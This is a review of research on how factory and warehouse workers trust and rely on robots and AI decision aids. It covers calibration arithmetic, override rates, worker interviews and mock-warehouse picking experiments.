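# People Working with Robots and AI Decision Aids in Factories and Warehouses: Evidence on Trust, Reliance, Productivity and Safety

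## Robots, decision aids and the meaning of well-calibrated trust

In many factories and warehouses, people work alongside robots and use software that gives advice. A robot arm holds a part while a person bolts it, a wheeled robot carries off what a person has picked, and a program recommends which castings to scrap or how many people to put on the night shift. The person still does part of the job and usually makes the final decision, so output and safety depend on both how well the machine works and how the person responds to it. An inspector can pass a cracked part by accepting a faulty recommendation or scrap a good part by rejecting a sound one. A mechanic who leans in close to a robot arm because it has never hit anyone risks being hit.

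Psychologists have studied such behaviour for decades as "trust in automation", starting with autopilots and process controllers. Economists and operations researchers have added company data on output, overrides and injuries. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, estimated that workplaces worldwide had more than 2 million robots at the end of 2018. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the robot chapter of the technical manual published by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, cites this figure.

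### Four working arrangements

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm used in an application where it shares a workspace with a person, with no fence between them. The term "collaborative" describes the application, so the same arm behind a fence would be an ordinary industrial robot. For example, on a pump assembly line, a cobot lifts a housing from a rack and holds it at chest height while a worker inserts and tightens the bolts. The cobot then puts the housing on a conveyor. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, studied disassembly in a laboratory, where 32 people took apart traction batteries with a virtual cobot in mixed reality.

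In a warehouse with fixed shelving, pickers spend much of the day walking and pushing a cart. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled robot that carries goods and finds its own way, can take over the cart and some of the walking. The robot drives to the next item's shelf and stops. A picker meets it there, reads on a screen which item to pick, takes it from the shelf, scans it and puts it in a bin on the robot. The robot then leaves for the next shelf or for packing, and the picker goes with it or turns to another robot nearby. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) carries goods in a similar way but follows a more fixed route.

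Other warehouses bring the shelves to the worker. Low robots drive under portable shelving units, lift them and carry them across a floor that people normally stay off. The worker stands at a fixed station, where a light or screen shows the right compartment, and moves the item from the shelf into an order bin. This worker rarely crosses the path of a moving robot, but the robots determine how fast the work arrives.

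A decision aid is software that recommends an action, such as rejecting a part or using a certain box, which a person can accept or override. On an inspection line, software might mark a casting as cracked from a photograph, and an inspector then examines it and either confirms the mark or passes the casting. A shift manager might get a forecast of tomorrow's orders and a proposal to put fourteen people on packing and nine on receiving. A laboratory can check the inspector's decision by cutting the casting open, but nobody can check the manager's decision that way, because the manager can try only one staffing plan on a given day.

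Real sites mix these arrangements. The picker who meets an AMR at a shelf is usually also following a sequence that software chose.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its job, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the system. The distinction owes much to the review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which placed the two at different points on one chain. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a warehouse picker who thinks the routing software is poor may follow it all day because departing from it means an awkward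 talk with a supervisor.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, go further and argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also play a part. Some evidence contradicts the intuition that people who trust automation more rely on it more. Lee and See report a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The scale measures a general disposition rather than trust in a particular machine, but the result is still a reason to measure behaviour separately. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, did so in a laboratory study of 30 people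 and a four-legged robot on construction-style tasks. They gave participants a 14-item trust questionnaire and separately recorded whether each person chose to delegate the task to the robot again.

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who have to run it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

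Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They also describe two finer properties, which matter in factories because machines are seldom equally good at everything. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An inspection camera might be excellent at detecting cracks and poor at detecting paint faults, and worse at both after oil mist has settled on the lens. An inspector who trusts it moderately for every fault, all day, could be well calibrated on average but still trust it too much or too little nearly every hour.

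Measures of case-by-case calibration must account for whether the system was right. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting a system when it is right, measured as the share of right outputs that people override. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that separated right from wrong advice in a similar way. They excluded studies that reported only how often people agreed with the system, because agreement alone does not show whether people should have agreed.

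### The arithmetic of a yes/no decision

For a decision with two possible answers, three numbers fix how accurate a person and an aid are together. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy, *u* the share of its right advice that the person overrides, and *o* the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. The final decision is right in two cases: the aid was right and the person followed it, or the aid was wrong and the person overrode it. Adding them gives

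joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

Schoeffer and colleagues set out the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides. Take an aid that is right 90% of the time and an inspector who overrides a tenth of its right advice and follows six tenths of its wrong advice, so that *p* = 0.90, *u* = 0.10 and *o* = 0.60. Over 1,000 parts the decisions fall out like this:

| | Inspector follows | Inspector overrides | Total |
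|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Aid is wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The final decision is right for the 810 parts where the inspector accepted correct advice and the 40 where the inspector overrode wrong advice. Joint accuracy is 0.85, lower than the 0.90 the aid would have reached alone, because the inspector also overrode correct advice on 90 parts.

The general condition for a person to add value follows in two lines. Joint accuracy must exceed *p*, so *p* − *pu* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) > *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides leaves

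(1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) > *pu*,

which means that the errors the person catches must outnumber the good recommendations the person throws out. Dividing through gives a more demanding-looking version, (1 − *o*)/*u* > *p*/(1 − *p*). With a 90% aid, a person has to override wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they override right advice. The inspector in the example manages four times. So this inspector can tell good advice from bad to a considerable degree, and still makes things worse.

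The required ratio rises steeply as aids improve, from about 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time to 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. With the 70% aid, the same inspector would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75. The inspector would break even with an aid that is right 80% of the time. A firm that installs a better camera and keeps the same checking routine may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if nobody behaves differently.

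The value of 0.60 for *o* is an illustration, though people do follow wrong advice that often in some settings. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The tasks were not industrial, and answers a model is unsure of are hard for anyone to judge.

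The inspector in the example made 850 right decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone, because the inspector overrode 90 good recommendations and caught only 40 errors. Over-reliance didn't contribute to this shortfall, since the 60 errors that the inspector followed would have gone through without an inspector too. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed an apparent contradiction in published experiments. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet researchers kept finding that most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong advice.

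Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgement. Over-reliance means relying more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-reliance means relying less often. Any loss that remains when the reliance level is right comes from poor discrimination, which means following the aid in the wrong cases. An inspector who misjudges the camera's general accuracy may only need to see its record, while one who knows the record but still overrules the camera on the wrong parts may need a clearer display or a better reason to look closely.

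This definition can disagree with the case-by-case one. If an inspector is never more accurate than the camera on any kind of part, the best policy is to follow the camera every time, which gives *u* = 0, *o* = 1 and joint accuracy equal to *p*. That is complete over-reliance by the case-by-case measure, but exactly the right reliance by Guo and colleagues' measure. The share of wrong outputs accepted is still worth recording because it is well defined, but a high value does not prove carelessness.

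Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If the 40 rescued parts were cracked brake components and the 90 spoiled ones were sound castings worth a few dollars each, a manager would be right to keep the inspector.

### Why an override rate settles so little

An override is a recorded decision to depart from a system's recommendation, whether or not the departure was an improvement. Companies can easily log overrides and compare their rate with the aid's error rate, but similar rates don't show that a person trusts the aid the right amount. In the worked example, the inspector overrides 130 of 1,000 recommendations, or 13%, while the camera's error rate is 10%. The override rate would also be 13% if the inspector caught all 100 errors and rejected 30 good recommendations, for a joint accuracy of 0.97, or if all 130 overrides were mistakes, for an accuracy of 0.77.

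Schoeffer and colleagues consider a wider case, in which an aid is 70% accurate and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. Final accuracy can then lie anywhere from 40% to 100%. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad and overrides at random, expected accuracy is 58%, well below the aid's 70%. They also show that, when the aid's accuracy is known, an override rate can establish only that a person is lowering accuracy. This must be so if the override rate is more than twice the aid's error rate, because correct overrides cannot outnumber the aid's errors. For a 90% accurate aid, the threshold is 20%. Override logs do not normally record the aid's accuracy, however, so even this conclusion needs an outside check on the right answers.

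Accuracy figures are easier to misread when faults are rare. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rarely the fault occurs. Suppose one casting in a hundred has a crack, and a camera marks 95% of the cracked castings and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 castings, it marks 95 cracked ones and 495 sound ones. The camera classifies 95% of all castings correctly, but about 84% of those it marks are sound. An inspector who overrides most of the marks may therefore be acting sensibly, though a manager who knew only the 95% figure would mistake this for stubborn distrust.

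In practice, responses to right and wrong advice should be scored separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends this after three studies, because resisting advice helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. One of the studies, which used reasoning puzzles, also gives reason for caution about relying on self-reports. Showing participants the AI's prediction raised their accuracy, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence, with no further gain in accuracy.

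Even good values for *u* and *o* don't show whether the advice caused a mistake. An inspector who passes a cracked casting that the camera also passed may have been misled by the camera, or may have missed the crack unaided. To separate the two, experimenters ask people to decide first and then show them the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. On a production line, however, the inspector usually sees the part and the camera's mark together, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out for real decisions in general, and a forced first guess may anchor the second. The choice of participants is also a weakness, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who don't have the pressure of finishing a shift or answering to a customer.

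The formula also needs adjusting when advice has more than two possible answers. When packing software recommends the wrong box out of twelve, a packer who overrides it can still choose another wrong box. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, whereas with a yes/no question they would always have been right. The term (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) therefore overstates the gain, and multiplying it by the chance that the person's own choice is correct fixes this.

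### Reliance on a robot that moves

These calculations don't carry over directly to a cobot or an AMR, because a worker at a shared bench receives no recommendation to accept or override. Reliance shows in how close the worker stands, how often they glance up, and whether they reach in before the gripper has stopped. Lee and See conceded that treating reliance as on or off was a simplification and that it is often graded. With moving machinery, the degree of reliance is most of what matters. Whether a gap of half a metre is appropriate depends on the arm's speed, what the arm is holding, and whether it will stop.

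Mobile robots also react to people. They use sensors to detect obstacles and steer around them or avoid a collision, so a picker who steps in front of a robot changes what it does next. An inspection camera, by contrast, classifies a casting the same way whatever the inspector thinks. A robot's *p* therefore depends partly on how people behave around it, so researchers cannot measure it first and combine it with human behaviour afterwards.

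Wrong movements are also rare, which makes it hard to estimate how people respond to them and hard for workers to learn about them. OSHA notes that robot programs commonly include movements that occur infrequently and so catch people by surprise. A worker who has watched five thousand identical cycles knows the usual cycle well but has almost no evidence about the rare one. The manual names over-familiarity as the most common human error in integrating and programming robots. Workers who know the application well put themselves in a hazardous position while programming, troubleshooting or maintaining it. The manual adds that robots with payloads as low as 3 kilograms can look harmless and still do very dangerous jobs. This is a physical example of Lee and See's specificity, since a worker may be right that the arm is gentle but wrong about the blade on the end of it.

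Caution can also slow work, as when a picker stops for every passing AMR to avoid a collision that might never happen. Workers whose behaviour was well calibrated would watch a robot more closely when it was more likely to do harm. Researchers can only measure this indirectly, through signs such as distance, glances or waiting time, and each of these can be interpreted in several ways. For example, a worker may stand close to a robot arm because they trust it, because the aisle is narrow or because they have a quota to meet.

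### Experiments, comparisons and records

Studies differ in how well they can separate a machine's effect from other changes at a workplace. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to robots or aids by chance, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately include wrong advice and count *u* and *o* exactly, while in a field experiment they randomise real workers or orders during normal operations.

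A before-and-after study with a control group compares the change at sites that adopted a robot with the change over the same period at sites that did not. If output rose by 8% at the sites that adopted one and by 5% at the others, the estimated effect is three percentage points. This assumes that output would have grown at the same rate in both groups if neither had adopted a robot.

Descriptive records, such as override logs, production counts and accident files, cover real work on a larger scale than most experiments. They show what happened at the sites that kept them, but unless there is a comparison group, they cannot show what would have happened without the robot or software.

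## What workers say about trusting robots: surveys, interviews and observation on site

Researchers usually study workers' trust in robots through questionnaires or interviews, and a few have spent months listening to workers talk about their work. Workers can explain things that override logs and accident files leave out, such as fear of losing their jobs or resentment that nobody consulted the night shift. It is harder to tell from these studies whether the robot deserves the workers' trust, because few of them also record how well it worked.

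### What a trust questionnaire measures

Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2015), in *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration*, built a questionnaire for industrial robots because the existing ones dealt with cash machines, process controllers or military robots. They first interviewed 21 people at Cranfield University in England, for about four minutes each, who had just taken steel pipes from two robot arms. All 21 talked about how the robots moved, and 20 talked about whether the robot and its gripper were reliable. Eighteen mentioned size, and 17 mentioned personal safety.

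The researchers used these answers to write 24 statements and tested them on 155 people in three laboratory trials. In two of the trials, participants attached plastic fittings to pipes that a robot held out to them. In the third, they pinned down an aircraft sub-assembly that a much larger robot arm had placed on a stand. The researchers then used statistical analysis to reduce the list to ten statements, which people rate on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four concern safe co-operation, such as "The size of the robot did not intimidate me", and four concern reliability, such as "I knew the gripper would not drop the components". The last two, including "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable", concern motion and speed, and agreeing with them indicates less trust.

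Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related statements, was 0.80 for safety, 0.71 for reliability and 0.61 for motion. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Only the four reliability statements are about whether the robot does its job, while the other six are mostly about feeling safe and at ease. Two workers could therefore get the same total even if one feels safe near the arm but doubts it can do the job and the other has the opposite view. A factory would learn more from the three separate scores than from the total.

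The 155 participants were university students and staff, 99 of whom had no experience of robots or automation, and nobody did the task more than three times. Charalambous and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with people who know industrial robots well. They also suggest varying the gripper's reliability, which they had not done, so it is unclear how far the score falls when a gripper starts dropping parts. Average scores on the original 24 statements were almost the same in the three trials, at 94 to 97 out of 120, although one robot could lift 200 kilograms and another only 20. People may have trusted the robots equally, or the statements may not be very sensitive to differences between machines.

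Engineers have used a trust score as a design target. Connected Everything (2019), a British research network for digital manufacturing, describes a project that aimed to build human reactions into the computer models engineers use to plan robot workstations. After laboratory trials, the project settled on a target score above 25 on the Cranfield trust scale, with the robot running at about 550 millimetres per second. If the project added up ten five-point answers, totals could run from 10 to 50, and a person who answered "neutral" throughout would score 30. A robot could then pass even if people were, on balance, slightly uneasy about it. Raising the threshold would not solve the main problem, because people's comfort with an arm's speed is no evidence that the arm will stop in time. Slowing a robot until people relax may make it safer, but smoothing its movements may raise the score without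 reducing the danger.

In *Addressing Trust and Negative Attitudes Toward Robots in Human-Robot Collaborative Scenarios*, Nenna, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) used the same ten statements to test whether people who dislike robots in general also distrust the one they work with. The study concerns industrial work, but its participants were 17 university students in a laboratory. They first filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Each student then assembled a metal plate with a cobot six times, sometimes while doing mental arithmetic, and rated their trust in the cobot.

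Students with more negative attitudes toward robots reported somewhat more trust, the opposite of what one might expect. The correlation was 0.35, and one that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. Among the eight men it was 0.76 and statistically significant. Nenna and colleagues also report many narrower correlations, some of them significant, but the p-values fit 51 data points better than 17, which suggests that each student was counted three times. The study gives no good reason to expect that a worker who dislikes the idea of robots will distrust a particular cobot after using it, but it is far too small to rule this out.

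### Distrust may be more than low trust

On a single trust scale, distrust is the lowest score, but the sociologist Niklas Luhmann considered it a separate attitude. He argued that nobody can prepare for everything that might happen, so people simplify by settling on one expectation. People who trust expect the other party to do what it should and stop worrying about other possibilities, while people who distrust expect a bad outcome and take precautions against it. Someone who does neither has no settled expectation and has to keep watching.

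A worker in their first week beside a cobot may watch the arm constantly because they don't know what it will do next. A colleague with years of experience may keep well out of reach because they are sure it will hit somebody. Both would get a low trust score, but the new worker may only need more time with the machine, while the colleague probably wants proof that a particular fault has been fixed.

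People can also trust and distrust something at the same time, because they trust it to do some things and not others. The management scholar Roy Lewicki and colleagues made this argument about relations between people. A worker may trust a cobot to lift a pump housing without dropping it and still expect it to reduce their overtime. "Do you trust the robot?" is a poor question for that worker, because the answer depends on whether it refers to the lifting or the overtime.

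Some statistical evidence supports this view. The Trust in Automation Scale, a widely used questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, mixes positive and negative statements, and its designers reversed the scoring of the negative ones to produce a single score. In later analyses by Spain and colleagues and by Pöhler and colleagues, separate scores for trust and distrust fitted people's answers better. But the two scores are strongly negatively correlated, so measuring both may add little in practice. Negative statements may also group together just because people respond differently to negative wording. This may partly explain why the two motion statements in the Cranfield questionnaire group together, since both are negative. However, a third negative statement, about the gripper, grouped with the positive ones on reliability.

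### From the announcement to routine use

Ten workers at a semiconductor factory gave an unusually full account of how attitudes to robots change over time. Workers there hand silicon wafers to a robot, which loads them into processing equipment and returns them when the equipment has finished. A researcher interviewed seven operators, two shift leads and a dispatcher for about an hour each on two consecutive days. Some had first encountered a robot within the past month, while others were long used to them. The researcher did not follow anyone over time, so workers described the early days from memory, influenced by what had happened since.

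Before the robots came, many workers feared being replaced, and some were angry. Some heard colleagues in departments that already had robots curse the machines, and so had a poor opinion of them before working with them. Others looked forward to something new or expected less stress. One worker thought the robot would do everything by itself, but found that people still had to clear its errors, move it and unload it.

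Workers received brief training at the machine, which covered the most common faults. They learned the rest by trial and error or by watching whoever was fixing a problem, and one estimated that 80% of the learning was self-taught. The night shift had no technicians. Workers interacted with the robots mainly when dealing with faults, which affects how well their trust matches the robots' reliability. An operator who pays attention to a robot only when it stops sees nearly all of its failures but few of its successes, and so may know its faults in detail but have a poor idea of how rare they are.

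Attitudes improved once the robots were part of the routine and the job cuts that workers had feared had not happened, but opinions of the robots' usefulness fell. Workers had hoped for relief but found that some procedures had become more complicated. They now had to wait for the robot to finish and be careful where they left a cart. Several had resigned themselves to this. Managers had decided where the robots would go without asking the people who knew the work, and some workers enjoyed it when the robots failed, because they could have predicted the problem. A single trust score might have hidden these changes, because the fall in fear could have cancelled out the fall in expectations.

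Buchner and colleagues used questionnaires in a semiconductor cleanroom and also found that workers' ratings of robots, with and without safety fences, improved with longer use. The ratings were still stable after a year. The questionnaires covered co-operation, usability, perceived safety and stress, so they measured the general experience of working with the robots more than confidence in them.

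There is less detail about assembly workers. *Operators' Experience of Trust in Manual Assembly with a Collaborative Robot* (Nordqvist and Lindblom, 2018) is a three-page paper on operators' trust in a cobot. Meissner, Trubswetter and colleagues interviewed 17 assembly workers with differing amounts of experience, from four manufacturers, about what would be likely to make them accept working closely with robots. Acceptance is a looser idea than trust, because when a cobot is part of the workstation, workers who want to keep their jobs have to accept it, whatever they think of it.

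Studies that question the same workers before and after a robot arrives would not have to rely on their memories of the time before. The University of Skövde's *Upskilling or deskilling in robotized environments (KOMPARO)*, a project with the truck makers Scania and Volvo, examines how working with robots affects operators. It runs from April 2025 to March 2028, long enough to follow operators from a robot's arrival to routine use.

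### Fear, failures and preparation in warehouses

Warehouse managers describe much the same resistance at the start. *Human Factors Influencing the Implementation of Cobots in High Volume Distribution Centres* (2021) draws on interviews with project managers and innovation leads at four companies in the Netherlands, identified only as A to D. The researchers picked out 66 telling incidents from the interviews. The study calls all the machines cobots, but they included a truck that follows a picker, a two-armed robot and an autonomous mobile robot (AMR).

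Company D had the most trouble. Its manager saw more fear than curiosity and was surprised that the technicians resisted too. The little support there was disappeared when the robot failed. At company C, where managers had not told everyone about the robots in advance, workers used them too little. New temporary workers, some of whom spoke no Dutch, arrived every day, and the manager found them less committed to the robots than permanent staff were. The temporary workers also had little chance to learn what the robots could do, because someone who works beside a robot for only one shift may see no failures or only failures.

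Company B prepared much more thoroughly. It informed every level of the organisation, set up an information corner, held monthly meetings and gave each operator training and a certificate. Its operators were enthusiastic, and some ran their own tests by stepping in front of a robot without warning. This is a sensible way to learn whether a robot stops for a person in plain view, but it doesn't test how the robot responds when somebody comes round the end of a shelf.

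The study concludes that good preparation increases trust, and the contrast between B and C fits that. Yet productivity fell short of expectations at both companies. B's manager said that the robots were too slow to be profitable. C's manager blamed poor preparation, but B's experience suggests that better preparation might have won workers' trust without raising productivity to the expected level. The evidence on trust at all four companies is also second-hand. Many of the people who described how workers felt were responsible for introducing the robots, and they had reason to attribute resistance to workers' character or lack of information.

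Workers who doubted reassurances about their jobs were judging what their employer might do with the robot rather than the robot itself, and some managers privately agreed with them. The manager at company A said that the robots had no effect on staffing but that people did not believe it. At company C, nobody had lost a job, but the manager said that in a downturn a robot might be cheaper to keep than a person. The manager at company D thought that robots might replace jobs in five or ten years.

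For *From Implementation to Acceptance*, Bosch, Caris and colleagues interviewed 20 operators, assistant foremen and coordinators at two warehouses of a logistics company headquartered in Belgium. The company had bought autonomous mobile robots to carry pallets from the receiving area to storage, where truck drivers still had to lift the pallets onto the shelves. Neither warehouse had fully adopted the robots. The 12 interviewees at a chemicals warehouse had only had an introduction to them, while the eight at a clothing warehouse had seen them on trial.

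In the early results, bad experiences with previous technology or with trials made some people sceptical and led others to reject the robots completely. Bosch and colleagues suggest demonstrating safety as a first step towards regaining trust. If a company tests an unfinished robot on its own staff, they may keep judging later versions by the faults of the first. Their distrust would be accurate during the trial and mistaken only if the robot improved, but workers who avoided the robot might never learn that it had.

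In *Introducing Robots in a Warehouse*, Kacafirkova, Elprama and colleagues (2025) tried to track workers' views of AMRs while the robots were in use at a distribution warehouse of the Belgian supermarket company Colruyt. A technical team was developing the robots on site. The researchers combined interviews and ethnography (prolonged observation of people in their own setting) with surveys at intervals. They compared a plain robot with versions that had a name, eyes or a display. Controlled experiments have since been better able to isolate the effect of such features.

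Employees were too busy in peak seasons to fill in the surveys, and the robots had technical problems, so the researchers had to adopt a more flexible approach. The missing responses are unlikely to be random. If workers skip a survey in the weeks when they are rushed and the robots keep stopping, the average will leave out the time when trust was probably lowest. Faults also make it harder to compare designs. If the robot with eyes broke down more often than the plain one, workers might like it less for reasons unrelated to its eyes. Colruyt funded the study and took its findings into account as it introduced the robots.

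### When software sets the target

Many warehouse workers are also timed by software. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines how workers respond to this tracking at Amazon's fulfilment centres, where the company stores and packs online orders. The study has little evidence on robots, but it shows workers following a system closely while thinking poorly of it.

The two-year ethnography took place in three online communities run by workers. Cheon read them for a few hours a week from September 2020, and for at least 20 hours a week during two periods in 2021 and 2022. Cheon also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states, for an average of 81 minutes each. The researchers had no direct access to the warehouses, and they argue that a partnership with Amazon would have restricted what they could publish.

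Workers scan a barcode at nearly every step. The software uses the time between scans to calculate an hourly rate, which workers can see on a screen and managers can check at any time. Workers who fall below the expected rate may face discipline or dismissal. For new pickers, that rate is over 200 items an hour, according to posts in the communities. A few minutes without a scan count as "time off task", which the worker may have to explain.

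Nearly all the interviewees said the records were often wrong. Scanners logged people out in the middle of a task. When a conveyor broke down, the stoppage could count against the person waiting beside it. The system recorded one worker as on a break for an hour when they had been working. The rate barely reflected how hard an item was to handle. Some jobs, such as restocking workstations, produced no scans, so somebody had to enter them by hand.

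Workers had to persuade a manager to correct a tracking mistake. Some managers accepted an explanation and cleared the record, while others gave a warning. A worker whose break was wrongly logged said that a good relationship with management had helped, and that others might not be so lucky. One interviewee accused managers of editing hours to improve their own figures. Cheon and Erickson contrast this with ride-hailing, where earlier research found that drivers felt they had more control over people than over the software. In the warehouses, it was the managers who were unpredictable, so how far workers could trust the tracking system depended on which manager was on duty to correct its mistakes.

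Workers responded with what they called tricks to get easier tasks, change the order of steps so that their recorded rate went up, or stretch a break slightly. Friends at neighbouring stations covered for each other. Some of these tricks separated the scan from the physical movement of the goods, so a worker's recorded rate could rise even though the goods moved no faster. Recorded rates can therefore overstate output.

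Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory that paid bonuses for exceeding a quota. He and his coworkers turned beating the quota into a game. The game relieved their boredom and gave them some control, but it also made them work harder for the company, because playing a game means accepting its rules. Amazon's workers similarly resist the rate by finding ways to hit it. This seems right for tricks that speed up the work, but less so for tricks that only change the record or lengthen a break, since the company gains nothing from those.

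In either case, the workers' behaviour is poor evidence of trust. A manager who saw them hitting the target every hour could conclude that they had accepted the system, even though many thought it was inaccurate and unfair. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters most in workplaces like this, where people can lose their jobs for refusing to follow a system.

### Attitudes without a record of the robot

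Researchers need to know both what the robot did and what workers thought of it to judge whether trust is well calibrated. None of these site studies compares workers' trust with a count of the robot's stops, drops or wrong turns over the same period. At the semiconductor factory, such a count would have shown whether attitudes improved because the robots got better, because workers got better at dealing with faults, or because the threat to jobs had faded. The interviews most directly support the last explanation, which is unrelated to the robots' reliability.

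Even with a fault log, researchers could not say whether four out of five is the correct level of trust in a robot that completes 98% of its tasks, because the two scales have no common unit. They could still test whether trust changes as it should, falling when faults become more common and recovering after a repair. They could also test what Lee and See call specificity, by checking whether workers rate the robot lower on the tasks it does badly. Both tests need repeated measurements of trust in particular functions, and even general measurements were hard to get in a busy warehouse at Colruyt.

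Survey respondents are also a selected group, because the workers who dislike the robots most may leave or move to another department. Average trust then rises even though nobody has changed their mind. If 100 workers rate their trust in a new robot, 60 at 4 and 40 at 2, the average is 3.2. If half of those who gave a 2 leave within a year and everyone else gives the same rating again, the average becomes (60 × 4 + 20 × 2) / 80 = 3.5. A manager could easily mistake this increase for growing trust. Researchers can avoid the mistake by comparing only people who answered both surveys or, better still, by interviewing those who left.

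Recruitment introduces other biases. The head of the automation department chose which semiconductor workers were interviewed, although the aim was a varied group. The Dutch study included only companies that had kept at least one type of robot in long-term use, which excluded warehouses where every robot had failed. The online communities of Amazon workers may attract people with complaints but may still miss the most exhausted. Many of the workers Cheon approached doubted that the request was independent of Amazon, or mentioned their non-disclosure agreements. Others said they had no energy left to talk, even for payment.

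## Laboratory and mock-warehouse experiments with robots

In a laboratory, researchers decide when the robot fails and which faults it misses, so they have the record of its errors that the site studies lacked. In three of the experiments below, the robot was preprogrammed to behave the same way for everyone, although participants believed it was doing something else. However, most participants were students, and they worked only briefly, on orders and circuit boards that were not for real customers.

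### Leading the robot or following it

A robot that carries bins for a warehouse picker can lead the way to the next shelf, or it can follow the picker, who reads the location and walks there. Switching between the two takes little more than changing the software and moving the screen, so even a small gain in output would be worthwhile.

Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster (2021), in *In Control or under Control?*, compared leading a robot with following one in a mock warehouse. According to *Mens en robot in magazijn* (2020), TKI Dinalog's report on the Dutch project behind the experiment, 60 people picked orders from 300 locations in two aisles. The participants were students, and the researchers staged the robot's apparent intelligence. People were 8.3% more productive on average when they led the robot, but made 0.66 fewer errors every 20 minutes when they followed it, as Hosseini, Le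 Blanc and colleagues report in *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom* (2024).

Whether leading is better therefore depends on how much work an error creates. If a picker makes 100 picks an hour when following, leading would add about eight picks and about two errors an hour, so it would be worthwhile only if correcting an error took less work than roughly four picks. At 200 picks an hour, the limit would be about eight picks. An error that a packer notices at the next bench may well take less work than that to correct, but one that reaches a customer means a return and a second delivery. Faster work also brings more chances to make a mistake, but that would explain the whole difference in errors only if followers were already making about eight errors every 20 minutes (0.66 divided by 0.083).

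The speed result has had more publicity than the accuracy result. The trade-press article *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (MHL News, 2024) quotes the 8.3% figure from a *Harvard Business Review* piece but does not mention that leaders made more errors. The quoted passage explains the gain using self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

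Evidence on job satisfaction does not fit well with the idea that leading the robot made pickers faster by making the work more rewarding. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster (2023), in *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers*, found that working with a robot raised pickers' job satisfaction whether they led or followed it, but raised it more when they followed. Following also improved their self-esteem. Pickers who led may instead have walked faster because no robot was in front of them.

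Despite the average result, some pickers may do better following the robot than leading it. Rotterdam School of Management, where the researchers worked, describes leading as more productive "in many cases" and says the difference depends on the picker's personality. A robot could also adapt to its partner instead of using a fixed rule. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024), a user study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested an adaptive task planner and found links between people's leadership styles and their collaboration with the robot, but leaves those links for further research.

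*Logistics Research* published *In control or under control?* in February 2026, under the same full title as the March 2021 working paper. The article has been peer reviewed, but it and the working paper are best counted as one experiment, so the 8.3% figure still needs independent confirmation.

### A heavier load behind the robot

Hosseini and colleagues used the same lead-or-follow comparison and added the amount of work as a second variable. Between September and December 2022, 352 students at a Dutch vocational school for shipping and transport each picked orders with a real automated guided vehicle. They were training for logistics jobs, but their average age was 18, and 54% had never picked an order before. Each worked alone for nine to thirteen minutes in a room with four aisles and 162 storage locations, and received course credits for taking part.

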